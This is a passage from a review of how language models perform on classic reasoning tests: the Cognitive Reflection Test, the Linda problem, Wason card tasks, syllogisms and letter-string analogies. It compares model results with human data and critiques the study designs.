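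The scores also predicted choices about time and risk. Of the people who solved all three problems, 60% preferred $3,800 next month to $3,400 this month, compared with 35% of those who solved none. When the choice was between a certain $500 and a 15% chance of a million dollars, 60% of the high scorers and 31% of the low scorers took the gamble. Across all the choices, the correlations were modest, at .12 for patience and .22 for accepting gambles that were worth more on average than the certain amount. Still, of the tests Frederick compared, including college entrance exams, only this one was related to all four kinds of decision he examined.

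*The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* suggests that intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try, while the CRT also measures their tendency to stop at the first answer that seems good enough.

### Reflection or arithmetic?

The problems also require arithmetic, so a high score could simply mean that someone is good with numbers. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated reflection from calculation by dividing each problem into two steps, avoiding the tempting answer and then working out the right one. They measured reflection as the share of answers that were not the tempting one, and calculation as the share of those answers that were correct. Someone who answers 20 cents to the bat-and-ball problem gets credit for reflection but not for calculation.

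Sinayev and Peters found that numeric ability helped to predict good decisions, and that reflection added nothing once they had accounted for it. They also questioned some of Frederick's evidence, citing a later study in which 58% of people got problems like the banana and bagel problem wrong even though these had no tempting wrong answer.

*The false allure of fast lures* (2020) and *Reflection on cognitive reflection testing* supported the arithmetic explanation. Both found that the tempting answers did not explain why CRT problems predict other things. The first described CRT problems as excellent maths problems, but not a special kind.

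Attali and Bar-Hillel, who had published that result, then joined Frederick and others in an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues compared eight CRT problems with eight maths problems of similar difficulty that had no dominant tempting answer. The CRT problems predicted more than the maths problems did, and the additional predictive power came from reflection. This is the best evidence for Frederick's interpretation, because the comparison holds difficulty roughly constant and two of the researchers had previously argued against him. But it does not make the arithmetic irrelevant, and *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive* (2026), which uses five newer CRT problems, warns that scores may partly reflect numeracy.

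### People who have seen the problems before

The three problems are now so well known that many participants have seen them before. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues that this weakens the claim that the test shows people overriding an intuition in the moment. A person who remembers the answer "5 cents" can give it without overriding an intuition.

People learn little from simply repeating the test, however. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 online participants who took the test up to 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 correct answers per exposure, or about one per 40 attempts. The whole gain came from a minority who kept spending time on the problems, and later scores predicted other behaviour just as well as earlier scores did.

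Other studies found more of an effect. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019) showed that long-standing members of an online panel answered the bat-and-ball problem, and problems that merely resembled it, differently from newcomers. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (2015), a review of 118 studies by Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, found signs that exposure over the years mattered, but this result came only from the online studies.

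These findings don't apply directly to language models. People who retake the test see the questions again but aren't shown the answers, whereas a model's training data can contain both.

### One hundred and fifty new problems

GPT-3 had given the tempting answer to all three original problems in Binz and Schulz's study. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, considered three famous problems too few, and likely to be in the training data. They prepared 50 new problems of each type:

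- **Prices.** A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.
- **Workers.** If 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, how long do 4 people need for 4 jackets? The answer is 7 hours, not 4.
- **Doubling.** A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. It half fills the cave after 59 days, not 30.

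A program generated the first two types, and research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the third. The researchers recruited 500 people online, gave each of them one problem of each type, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. The remaining 455 answered 38% of the problems correctly, close to the 41% in Frederick's original data, and gave the tempting answer to 55%.

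The researchers tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in ChatGPT, at a temperature of zero. Most of the smallest models' answers made no sense or were wrong in an unexpected way. For example, GPT-1 answered "a lot" to the question about the bats. Fewer than 5% of these models' answers were the intuitive but wrong ones.

The larger models understood the problems well enough to give the tempting wrong answer. The three davinci models, the largest versions of GPT-3, did so 70% to 90% of the time. One of them, davinci-003 (called GPT-3.5 in Kosinski's first false-belief study), did so on 80% of the problems and solved only 5%. The problems were new, so it could not have been repeating famous wrong answers word for word, but it could have learned the general pattern from them.

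ChatGPT reversed the trend. The version based on GPT-3.5 solved 59% of the problems, and the one based on GPT-4 solved 96% and never gave the tempting answer. The latest commercial models avoid such errors too, according to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*

Hagendorff and colleagues interpret this sequence to mean that growing ability first made models more prone to intuitive errors, then less prone. The totals fit that interpretation, but performance on the three types of problem did not improve together.

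### A right answer from repeating a number

Two of the smaller GPT-3 models, babbage and curie, each solved 15% of the problems. All but one of their correct answers were to problems about workers. In the jacket problem, the number 7 appears three times and the number 4 twice, so a model that just repeats the most common number gets the right answer, 7. This strategy also works for the original widget problem, in which 5 appears three times and 100 twice.

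Babbage solved 44% of the worker problems, while people solved 31%. On these problems alone, Babbage would seem more reflective than the average person, even though it rarely understood the question. A model can solve them by repeating a number from the question, without resisting an intuition or calculating anything.

The preprint breaks the results down by problem type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including in experiments where the researchers forced or blocked written reasoning.

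| | Prices | Workers | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, told to use algebra | 42% | 26% | 16% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 version | 100% | 24% | 56% |
| The same, told not to explain | 80% | 28% | 88% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 version | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| The same, told not to explain | 84% | 80% | 100% |

The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT solved 59% of the problems overall. It solved every problem about prices but did slightly worse than people on the worker problems, giving the tempting wrong answer to 44% of them. We would not expect a general improvement in reflection to produce such uneven results across templates.

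### Forcing and blocking written reasoning

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps before answering, whereas davinci-003 replied with a short phrase such as "30 days". Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this difference in style explained the difference in scores.

With "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" added to the prompt, davinci-003 wrote out its reasoning every time. It gave the tempting wrong answer 29% of the time, down from 80%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%. Other errors nearly tripled, from 15% to 43%, because the model often set up the wrong equation or made a mistake in solving it. In Sinayev and Peters's terms, the instruction improved reflection much more than calculation. But the prompt also named the method, so the model didn't have to detect on its own that the obvious answer needed checking.

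The researchers asked the ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer, without an explanation. The models stopped writing out their reasoning, but their scores barely changed. The GPT-4 version solved 88% of the problems, down from 95%, and gave the tempting wrong answer 10% of the time, up from 0%.

Without written steps, the GPT-3.5 version's overall score did not change detectably, but it did worse on prices and much better on doubling, where its score rose from 56% to 88%. When free to explain its answer to the bat problem, it wrote a formula for exponential growth and took logarithms to reach 59 days. The problem only requires going back one day, and the extra steps leave more room for mistakes.

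*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, the published version of the study, infers that ChatGPT had well-developed intuitions that usually produced the right answer at once. The experiment supports the word "intuition" only in the sense that the models did not need to write out their steps. It doesn't identify how they computed the answer.

### Learning the template

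The researchers then gave davinci-003 solved examples before each problem. These examples improved its answers dramatically, without any instruction to reason:

- on worker problems, its score rose from 2% to 92% after two examples;
- on doubling problems, it rose from 12% to 92% after seven;
- on price problems, it rose from 0% to 78% after thirty.

The order matches the complexity of the rule needed for each type. For the worker problems, the model can copy the time from the prompt, and for the doubling problems it can subtract one from the total time. The price problems require a formula:

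answer = (total price − known price difference) / 2.

For the potato and camera, this gives (1.40 − 1.00) / 2 = 0.20. A model that has learned the formula can solve all 50 price problems without detecting the tempting wrong answer in any of them.

The 150 problems are therefore closer to three problems with different nouns and numbers than to 150 separate tests of reflection. Correct answers to them can't come from memory of the exact wording, but they could come from memory of a procedure. According to the preprint, ChatGPT had probably encountered enough similar problems in training to answer them intuitively, and human feedback during training may also have contributed. The preprint describes size alone as an unlikely explanation because the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT was probably about as large as davinci-003.

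Davinci-003 improved after seeing two worked examples, while the participants who took the test up to 25 times hardly improved. But the model's examples came with solutions, which is how CRT problems usually appear in textbooks and online discussions.

To test whether the pattern depended on arithmetic, Hagendorff and colleagues also used 50 semantic illusions, which are questions containing a false assumption that readers tend to miss. One question was which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. If a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and counted the first answer as intuitive only if the model answered the second question correctly.

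Davinci-003 fell for 72% of the illusions and caught 18%, while people fell for 64% and caught 26%. The two ChatGPT models caught 74% and 88%. No single formula solves these questions, so learned templates are a less convincing explanation for ChatGPT's results, though OpenAI may have trained it to correct users' mistakes. An instruction to check the question for invalid assumptions raised davinci-003's score to 54%, which suggests that it had often missed errors it could find. Someone who answers "Gaudí" in conversation might have noticed the wrong city and decided not to mention it, so the test measures both attention to the question and willingness to correct it.

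### Asking models to write the test

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write CRT problems instead of solving them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model. A valid problem needed a tempting wrong answer, a single correct answer, clear wording and only simple mathematics. It also could not be a published CRT problem or a superficial variation of one.

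Each model produced four problems in each of eight sessions, for a total of 256 across all the models. In half the sessions it had to invent the problems, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions that were not part of the CRT. Only 59 of the 256 problems (23%) were valid. The models then explained what was wrong with each failed problem, wrote advice for themselves and tried again, which raised the average share of valid problems to 44%.

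Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed for the same kind of reason as the first attempt. Because a few kinds of failure were very common, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a rate of about 75%. In one session, o4-mini chose the lily-pad problem on both attempts, reasoning each time that it was widely shared but not part of the CRT.

A simple calculation shows how much of the improvement could come from having another try. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a model retries only its failures, the expected final success rate is

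*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*.

Models that had to invent problems succeeded 17.2% of the time at first. A second try without any learning would raise that to about 31%, but they reached only 28%. Models that had to find existing questions rose from 28.9% to 60%, above the 49% that the same calculation predicts. Self-criticism therefore seems to have helped with finding questions but not with inventing them. The calculation is rough because it assumes that every failed problem was equally easy to replace.

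Weatherhead and colleagues report that reasoning models improved less than other models through self-correction, by 3.6 percentage points against 11.1. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's averages for each model, which work out to a gain of about 22 points in both groups. On either set of figures, training a model to reason at length did not make its self-correction more effective.

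The failure rate depends heavily on strict scoring. Three language models judged every problem, and any one of them could reject it. All three were also among the models being tested. Two graduate students checked a sample, and the labels they settled on after discussion matched the judges' only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Before that discussion, the students had agreed with each other about equally well. Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 problems would probably also fail under the rule against superficial variations.

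The study also had no human comparison group writing problems under the same rules, so it can't show that people would do better. Its low scores don't contradict the high scores on solving the CRT, because writing a new problem requires knowing which problems already exist and meeting several conditions at once. The study does show that a model can criticize its own work fluently without correcting the fault.

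### When there is nothing to override

Frederick's interpretation assumes that the wrong answer occurs to people and that they have to reject it. Sinayev and Peters's two measures also depend on this assumption, and applying them to the overall results from Hagendorff and colleagues makes this clear. "Reflection" below is the share of all answers that were not the tempting one, and "calculation" is the share of those non-tempting answers that were correct.

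| | Correct | Tempting | Reflection | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 45% | 84% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 95% | about 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 version | 59% | 15% | 85% | 69% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4 version | 96% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

Babbage appears twice as reflective as people on this measure, but it avoided the intuitive answer because it did not understand the questions well enough to produce it. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT gets a perfect score on the same measure, which doesn't show whether it rejected the intuitive answer or never produced it. It answered 88% of the problems correctly without written reasoning, so it plausibly never produced the intuitive answer for most of them. In that case, a correct answer is evidence that the model can solve this type of arithmetic problem, but not that it checks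 its initial answers.

Researchers could test whether tempting wrong answers affect models by giving them matched problems with and without one, as Meyer, Attali and colleagues did with people. If a model does as well on the bat-and-ball problem as on the banana-and-bagel problem, which has no tempting answer, the temptation probably has no effect on it. If it does worse on the bat and ball when the arithmetic is equally hard, the tempting answer is causing errors that reflection would have to overcome. The problems would need to be hard enough to produce some errors, because the comparison is uninformative if a model solves them all.

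The tempting answer is wrong in all 150 of Hagendorff and colleagues' problems, just as the speaker in the faux pas test never knows the important fact. A model could therefore do well by learning to avoid the obvious answer, or by applying the formula for price problems whenever it sees two items and a total. A small change to the problems would expose both habits. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents has recognised the famous problem and missed the change. Similarly, if lily pads take 48 days to cover an empty lake and cover the same additional area each day instead of doubling, they cover half of it in 24 days. The obvious answer is correct in both changed problems, so a test that mixed them with the originals would reward reading the question more than distrusting the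 obvious answer.

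## The Linda problem and the Wason cards with names and content changed

In the Linda problem, as in the Cognitive Reflection Test, the tempting answer is always wrong. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and most choose the second option.

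That answer breaks the conjunction rule, which holds for any two events A and B:

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(A).

If 5 of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, any feminist bank tellers must be among those 5. If 4 of the 5 are feminists, a woman picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. The second chance would equal the first if all 5 were feminists, but it can never be larger. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) makes the same point formally, stating that no Bayesian model can produce the conjunction fallacy.

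### What people mean by "probable"

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness. People judge how closely Linda resembles their picture of each option and use that resemblance in place of a probability. Adding feminism to the second option makes it resemble her more but cannot make it more probable.

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer replied in 1999 that many people don't take the question to be about mathematical probability. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by the evidence. The description of Linda is useless on the mathematical reading, because the second option can't be more probable whoever she is. But listeners assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant. People make far fewer errors when asked how many women like Linda are bank tellers and how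 many are feminist bank tellers, a question that can only be read numerically.

Both sides can explain that result. Tversky and Kahneman had also found fewer errors when the problem used counts, and they thought counting helps people notice that one group contains the other.

People might also take "a bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. On that reading the usual answer is correct, because the example above has four feminist tellers and only one other. Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In another version they asked which statement people would bet on. More than half still made the error in both versions, though fewer than with the original wording. Misreading therefore probably explains some but not all of the errors.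 A wrong answer is evidence of poor reasoning about probability only if the person understood the question as intended.

### Changing the details and the worked example

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Peek into Token Bias* whether models that solve such problems apply the conjunction rule or respond to familiar words. They say a model shows token bias when changes that don't affect the logic shift its answers in a predictable direction.

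To limit contamination, they had GPT-4 help write hundreds of new problems about everyday events, news stories, patients' symptoms and celebrities. They gave these to nine models from 2023 and 2024. Each problem had an altered twin, and they counted the pairs in which the model was right on only one of the two. If the change makes no difference, a model should gain about as many correct answers as it loses. The test statistic is

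*z* = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses).

One change replaced a detail that fits the person with one that doesn't. In the example, Kai is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The longer option originally says that he works in law enforcement and participates in cultural preservation organisations. The changed version says that he works in law enforcement and learns the ukulele. The conjunction rule gives the same answer for both versions.

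Another change affected only the solved example placed before each problem, which was either the Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob. The table shows results for six of the nine models, prompted without any instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Unfitting detail: gains | Losses | Bob instead of Linda: gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 160 | 4 | 18 | 164 |
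| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 | 13 | 110 |
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 | 73 | 157 |
| Llama 3 70B | 321 | 10 | 18 | 253 |
| Mistral Large | 388 | 8 | 18 | 286 |

The first comparison used 400 pairs and no solved example. For GPT-4 Turbo, *z* is (357 − 7)/√364, or about 18.3. A value above 2 would be unlikely by chance. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that models changed their answers to identical prompts on both the Linda and Wason tasks, but random changes would add to both gains and losses.

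GPT-4o had 360 gains, so it had solved at most 40 of the 400 original problems. Jiang and colleagues say the unfitting details lowered success, but their counts show that the details raised it. Representativeness predicts the same effect in people, since an unfitting detail removes the temptation to choose the conjunction. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models were not applying the conjunction rule. But Jiang and colleagues tested no people, and the result doesn't distinguish the models from people who make the usual error.

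With three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got nearly every problem right, and only one of its answers changed with the detail. It may have learned the conjunction rule from the examples or just learned to choose the shorter option, which is always correct in these problems.

The second comparison, with 500 pairs, looks more like a test of memorised wording. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong bias towards the name "Linda". They tested nine models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy fell significantly in 16 of the 18 cases. Mistral Large's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points when the name was Bob instead of Linda. GPT-4o showed no detectable change without step-by-step reasoning, but with it, the new name turned 64 correct answers wrong and 22 wrong answers right.

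The Linda and Bob examples differ in more than the name. Bob is a keen environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, a job that suits him far better than banking suits Linda. The question about him is which option is more "possible". The correct answer also comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example.

The reversal is the most serious problem. Jiang and colleagues say that the correct option came first in 400 of the 500 test problems and in a random position in the other 100. If they kept that order, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, regardless of the names.

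Option order can have effects this large. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *"Correct answers" from the psychology of artificial intelligence*, asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation about 1,000 times. It answered conservative in 99.6% of runs, and liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the options. A fair test of the name would change "Linda" to "Bob" and nothing else in the example.

Two other changes are also hard to interpret:

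- **Celebrities.** One problem asks whether Taylor Swift's first show on a tour is more likely to be a flop, or to be a flop and the tour to sell over a million tickets anyway. Changing her name to "Lauren" tended to improve the answers, but only 19 of 54 comparisons were significant, although the text of the paper claims all of them. The change also removes the reason for expecting huge ticket sales, so it works much like an unfitting detail.
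- **Hints.** Telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was facing a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy corrected 386 answers and spoiled 8. The model evidently knew how to solve such problems. But the hint also tells the model to read "likely" mathematically, so the earlier errors could have come from failing to notice the trap or from reading the question differently.

### Why the second Wason card is hard to see

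The Wason task also lets researchers change the content without changing the logic, and in people the content matters a great deal. To test a rule of the form "if P, then Q", the cards to turn are P and not-Q, like the A and the 7 in the version that GPT-3 received. For the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", the four cards work as follows:

| Visible side | Role | Can the hidden side break the rule? |
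|---|---|---|
| D | P | Yes, if it is not a 3 |
| F | not-P | No, the rule does not cover F |
| 3 | Q | No, a 3 may have any letter behind it |
| 7 | not-Q | Yes, if it is a D |

Most people choose D and 3. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16". Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason better when the subject matter supports the correct inference.

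Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in models. They wrote new rules of three kinds:

- **Realistic:** if passengers are travelling outside the US, they must have shown a passport.
- **Arbitrary:** if cards have a plural word, they must have a positive emotion.
- **Nonsense:** if cards have more bem, they have less stope.

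The researchers tested five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5. The 625 people in their first sample each answered one card problem. Accuracy was low, so they recruited another 360 people and offered a £0.50 bonus for a correct answer. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

People did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, but overall they did no better than guessing. Estimates from one regression imply that about 15% of people in the first sample would solve a typical realistic problem and 6% would solve an arbitrary one. Only the slowest 15% of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules, and they did not beat it on arbitrary ones.

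The five models, all now outdated, generally scored higher than people, and all did better on realistic rules. The advantage for realistic rules was statistically clear in Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and borderline in the other two.

The difference probably came from the reasoning about the rule, not from realistic cards being easier to classify. To solve the passport problem, a model must know that Buenos Aires is outside the US, and for the arbitrary rule above it must know that "crises" is plural. Lampinen and colleagues tested this knowledge separately by asking Chinchilla which of two cards matched each half of a rule, and it did about equally well for every kind of rule.

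They also tested familiar words separately from familiar rules. They shuffled the halves of realistic rules to get combinations such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The models still scored well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than on the sensible versions. When a rule contradicted common knowledge, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit when "parachute" was still on one of the cards, performance was generally close to chance. Familiar terms therefore seem to help even in an odd rule, as long as the rule doesn't conflict with what the model has learned. People did poorly on both kinds of rule.

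The models' mistakes were less human-like than their scores. People most often chose the two cards named in the rule. The models did this less often than people did, and they more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, such as the F above.

These comparisons depend on the scoring method. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much the question raised the probability of each answer, so that a model would not prefer an answer merely because its wording was common. When answers were scored by raw probability instead, the larger PaLM 2 solved over 75% of every kind of problem, including nonsense problems, and some models' errors became more like people's. The advantage of realistic over arbitrary rules remained in every model that scored above chance, so it is a firmer finding than any model's accuracy or pattern of errors.

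### Believable conclusions

Syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, allow a better-balanced test because researchers can vary validity and believability independently. Here is an invalid argument with a believable conclusion:

- All students read.
- Some people who read also write essays.
- Therefore some students write essays.

The people who write essays might all be non-students, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same form but makes people much less likely to accept the argument.

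Lampinen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of four arguments, combining valid and invalid forms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. A model that called every argument valid, or judged only by believability, would get half of them right. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, mainly because they accepted too many arguments with believable conclusions. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied more on believability than on validity. Problems that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

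Jiang and colleagues also included 200 syllogisms, but all had the same invalid form, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. When the premises were attributed to respected news organisations and universities, GPT-4o lost 63 correct answers and gained 2, while GPT-3.5 lost 1 and gained 33. Without valid arguments for comparison, these figures can't show whether the names affected the models' reasoning or just made the models more or less likely to answer yes.

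Even with the balanced design, the results depend on how researchers pose the question. Chinchilla was highly accurate and showed relatively little bias when it had to choose a conclusion from a list of all the possible ones. The bias was much stronger when it had to judge whether a single argument was valid.

### Reasoning models on cards and edited puzzles

Reasoning models have almost mastered card problems about duties but not those about arbitrary rules, according to Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 80 problems of each kind and tested nine open-weight models. A typical duty is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of six models solved without examples or instructions to reason step by step.

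| Model | Duties | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 99 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 68 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 53 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36 | 21 |

All nine models did better on rules about duties, as people do. Abe and colleagues cite earlier findings that fewer than 10% of people solve the abstract version. But duties are more familiar than arbitrary rules, and the task with duties is to check who might be breaking the rule instead of whether the rule is true. Lampinen and colleagues' arbitrary rules also contained the word "must", so that word alone is unlikely to explain the advantage.

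Abe and colleagues also used negation to separate two explanations of the usual human error. Suppose the cards show 7, 8, D and d, and the rule is that a card with an odd number has an uppercase letter on the other side. People tend to choose 7 and D, but the correct cards are 7 and d. They might be looking for cases that confirm the rule or matching the cards to its words. If the rule instead says "*not* an uppercase letter", confirmation leads to 7 and d, while matching still leads to 7 and D. People still tend to choose 7 and D, which is now the correct answer. Matching therefore explains both choices, and it produces the correct answer to the negated rule without any reasoning about what could break that rule.

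On rules about duties, gpt-oss-20b showed a strong matching bias. It turned the unnecessary Q card 52.5% of the time when the card matched a word in the rule, but 7.5% of the time when it did not. The larger reasoning models hardly ever turned that card.

On arbitrary rules, people typically miss the card that could disprove the rule, whereas these models usually turned it but often turned an unnecessary card too. The published percentages imply that gpt-oss-120b turned both necessary cards in 95% of these problems but solved only 70%, and that Qwen 3 32B turned both in 90% and solved 60%. The models also turned the unnecessary Q card more often when it did *not* match the rule's wording, which is the opposite of matching bias. A score that counts only perfect answers does not distinguish missing a necessary card from turning an extra one.

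*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used a formal theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems on which people should make particular mistakes. Across 38 models, a larger share of the more capable models' errors matched the predicted human mistakes. This share doesn't measure how many errors a model makes, so a more capable model could still make fewer mistakes overall.

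*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has a better control for memorised solutions than the one with Linda and Bob. It makes small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answer becomes obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and they can never all become the same colour. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, which makes them all maroon.

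The models they tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on the originals but tended to fail the easier versions, often by reusing steps from the famous solution. Malek and colleagues then put 64 of the easy puzzles into new settings, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the versions that resembled the originals. The models could evidently do more of the reasoning than they had shown on those versions, where the familiar wording interfered.

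### Telling the explanations apart

When a model chooses the feminist bank teller, it may be judging by resemblance, repeating an answer it has read in accounts of the experiment, or reading "probable" as "plausible". Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the question changes:

| Change | Resemblance | Imitation of published accounts | "Probable" means "plausible" |
|---|---|---|---|
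| A new person and story | Error remains | Error fades | Error remains |
| The added detail doesn't fit the person | Error fades | Error remains | Error fades |
| The question is which option to bet on | Error remains | Error remains | Error fades |

Jiang and colleagues' results cover the first two rows. Models made the error on new stories, but much less often when the detail did not fit. Word-for-word imitation is therefore a poor explanation, but resemblance and a different reading of the question remain possible. Framing the question as a bet, or adding the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", would help to separate these two explanations, but Jiang and colleagues tried neither.

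Lampinen and colleagues suggest that imitation could also work less directly, with models learning content effects by copying the faulty inferences people write down. Alternatively, relying on what is believable may help a model predict the next word, since most text describes believable situations. Changing the prompt cannot show which explanation is right, because both kinds of learning would have happened in training. Lampinen and colleagues propose training models on controlled sets of text to find out which features of the text produce the effect.

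In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge approached the same question through effects that psychologists usually measure in reaction times. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, and GPT-3 was more confident about such pairs. Because ordinary text rarely records reaction times, GPT-3 is less likely to have copied this effect directly. But it showed the reverse effect for months of the year, so it had not acquired the human pattern in general.

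A model can answer the Linda problem correctly every time by choosing the shorter option. Changing "and" to "or" would expose this. Linda is at least as likely to be "a bank teller or active in the feminist movement" as to be "a bank teller", so the longer option becomes correct. A model that applies the rules of probability would pass both versions, one that judges by resemblance would pass only the "or" version, and one that prefers short options would pass only the "and" version.

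## Letter-string analogies in invented alphabets

People solve letter-string analogies by working out a change from one example and applying it to another string. If abc becomes abd, for example, they might change ijk to ijl. The answer ijd also fits the example, if the rule is that the last letter turns into d. The problem therefore has no single correct answer, but people generally agree that ijl is better.

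The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string problems in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying analogy. They require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, but in the harder ones the solver must describe the letters in a new way, which psychologists call re-representation. If abc becomes abd, for example, then kji could become kjj (the last letter moves forward), lji (the letter furthest along the alphabet moves forward) or kjh (the string runs backwards, so the change does too). Psychologists take success on such problems as evidence that someone can find an abstract relation and apply it to unfamiliar material.

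Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve letter-string analogies. Mitchell also criticised a rival program, ACME, and Burns and Holyoak (1994) replied by having ACME solve the kji problem. Thirty years later, Mitchell and Keith Holyoak disagreed again, this time about language models.

### GPT-3 and the undergraduates

Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023. The model was davinci-003, which did badly on Hagendorff and colleagues' reflection problems. Most of the participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles.

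| Task | What the solver does | People | Odds of a correct answer, GPT-3 relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Fills the last cell of a 3 × 3 grid of digits | 40 | 1.88 when writing the answer, 6.27 when choosing it |
| Letter strings | Applies a change to a new string | 57 | 1.76 |
| Verbal analogies | Completes "A is to B as C is to ..." | 57 on the main test | No single figure; about equal or better on three of four sets |
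| Story analogies | Picks the story with the same causal structure | 54 | 0.37 |

An odds ratio of 1.76 is a moderate advantage. If people solved 60% of the letter-string problems, for example, GPT-3 would solve about 73%. People were clearly better on the story analogies, and 15 of the 54 participants got every one right.

The letter-string problems used six kinds of change: adding the next letter (abcd becomes abcde), moving the last letter forward (abcd becomes abce), moving the first letter back (bcde becomes acde), deleting a repeated letter (abbcd becomes abcd), replacing a letter that doesn't belong (abcwe becomes abcde) and sorting (adcbe becomes abcde). In the harder problems, the new string also differed from the example in form, such as by running backwards, doubling each letter or having an x after every letter. GPT-3 and the students both did worse the more of these differences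 there were, and their accuracy across 41 kinds of problem correlated at .70.

Some problems replaced letters with words. If abc becomes abd, "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on these. Its accuracy on letter-string problems in general depended somewhat on the format, and was lower when the problem was written as a complete sentence or when the prompt left out the line "Let's try to complete the pattern".

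Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had "a very general capacity to identify and generalize" patterns of relations without training on the task. This claim depends on both the type of problem and its wording being new to the model.

### Shuffling the alphabet

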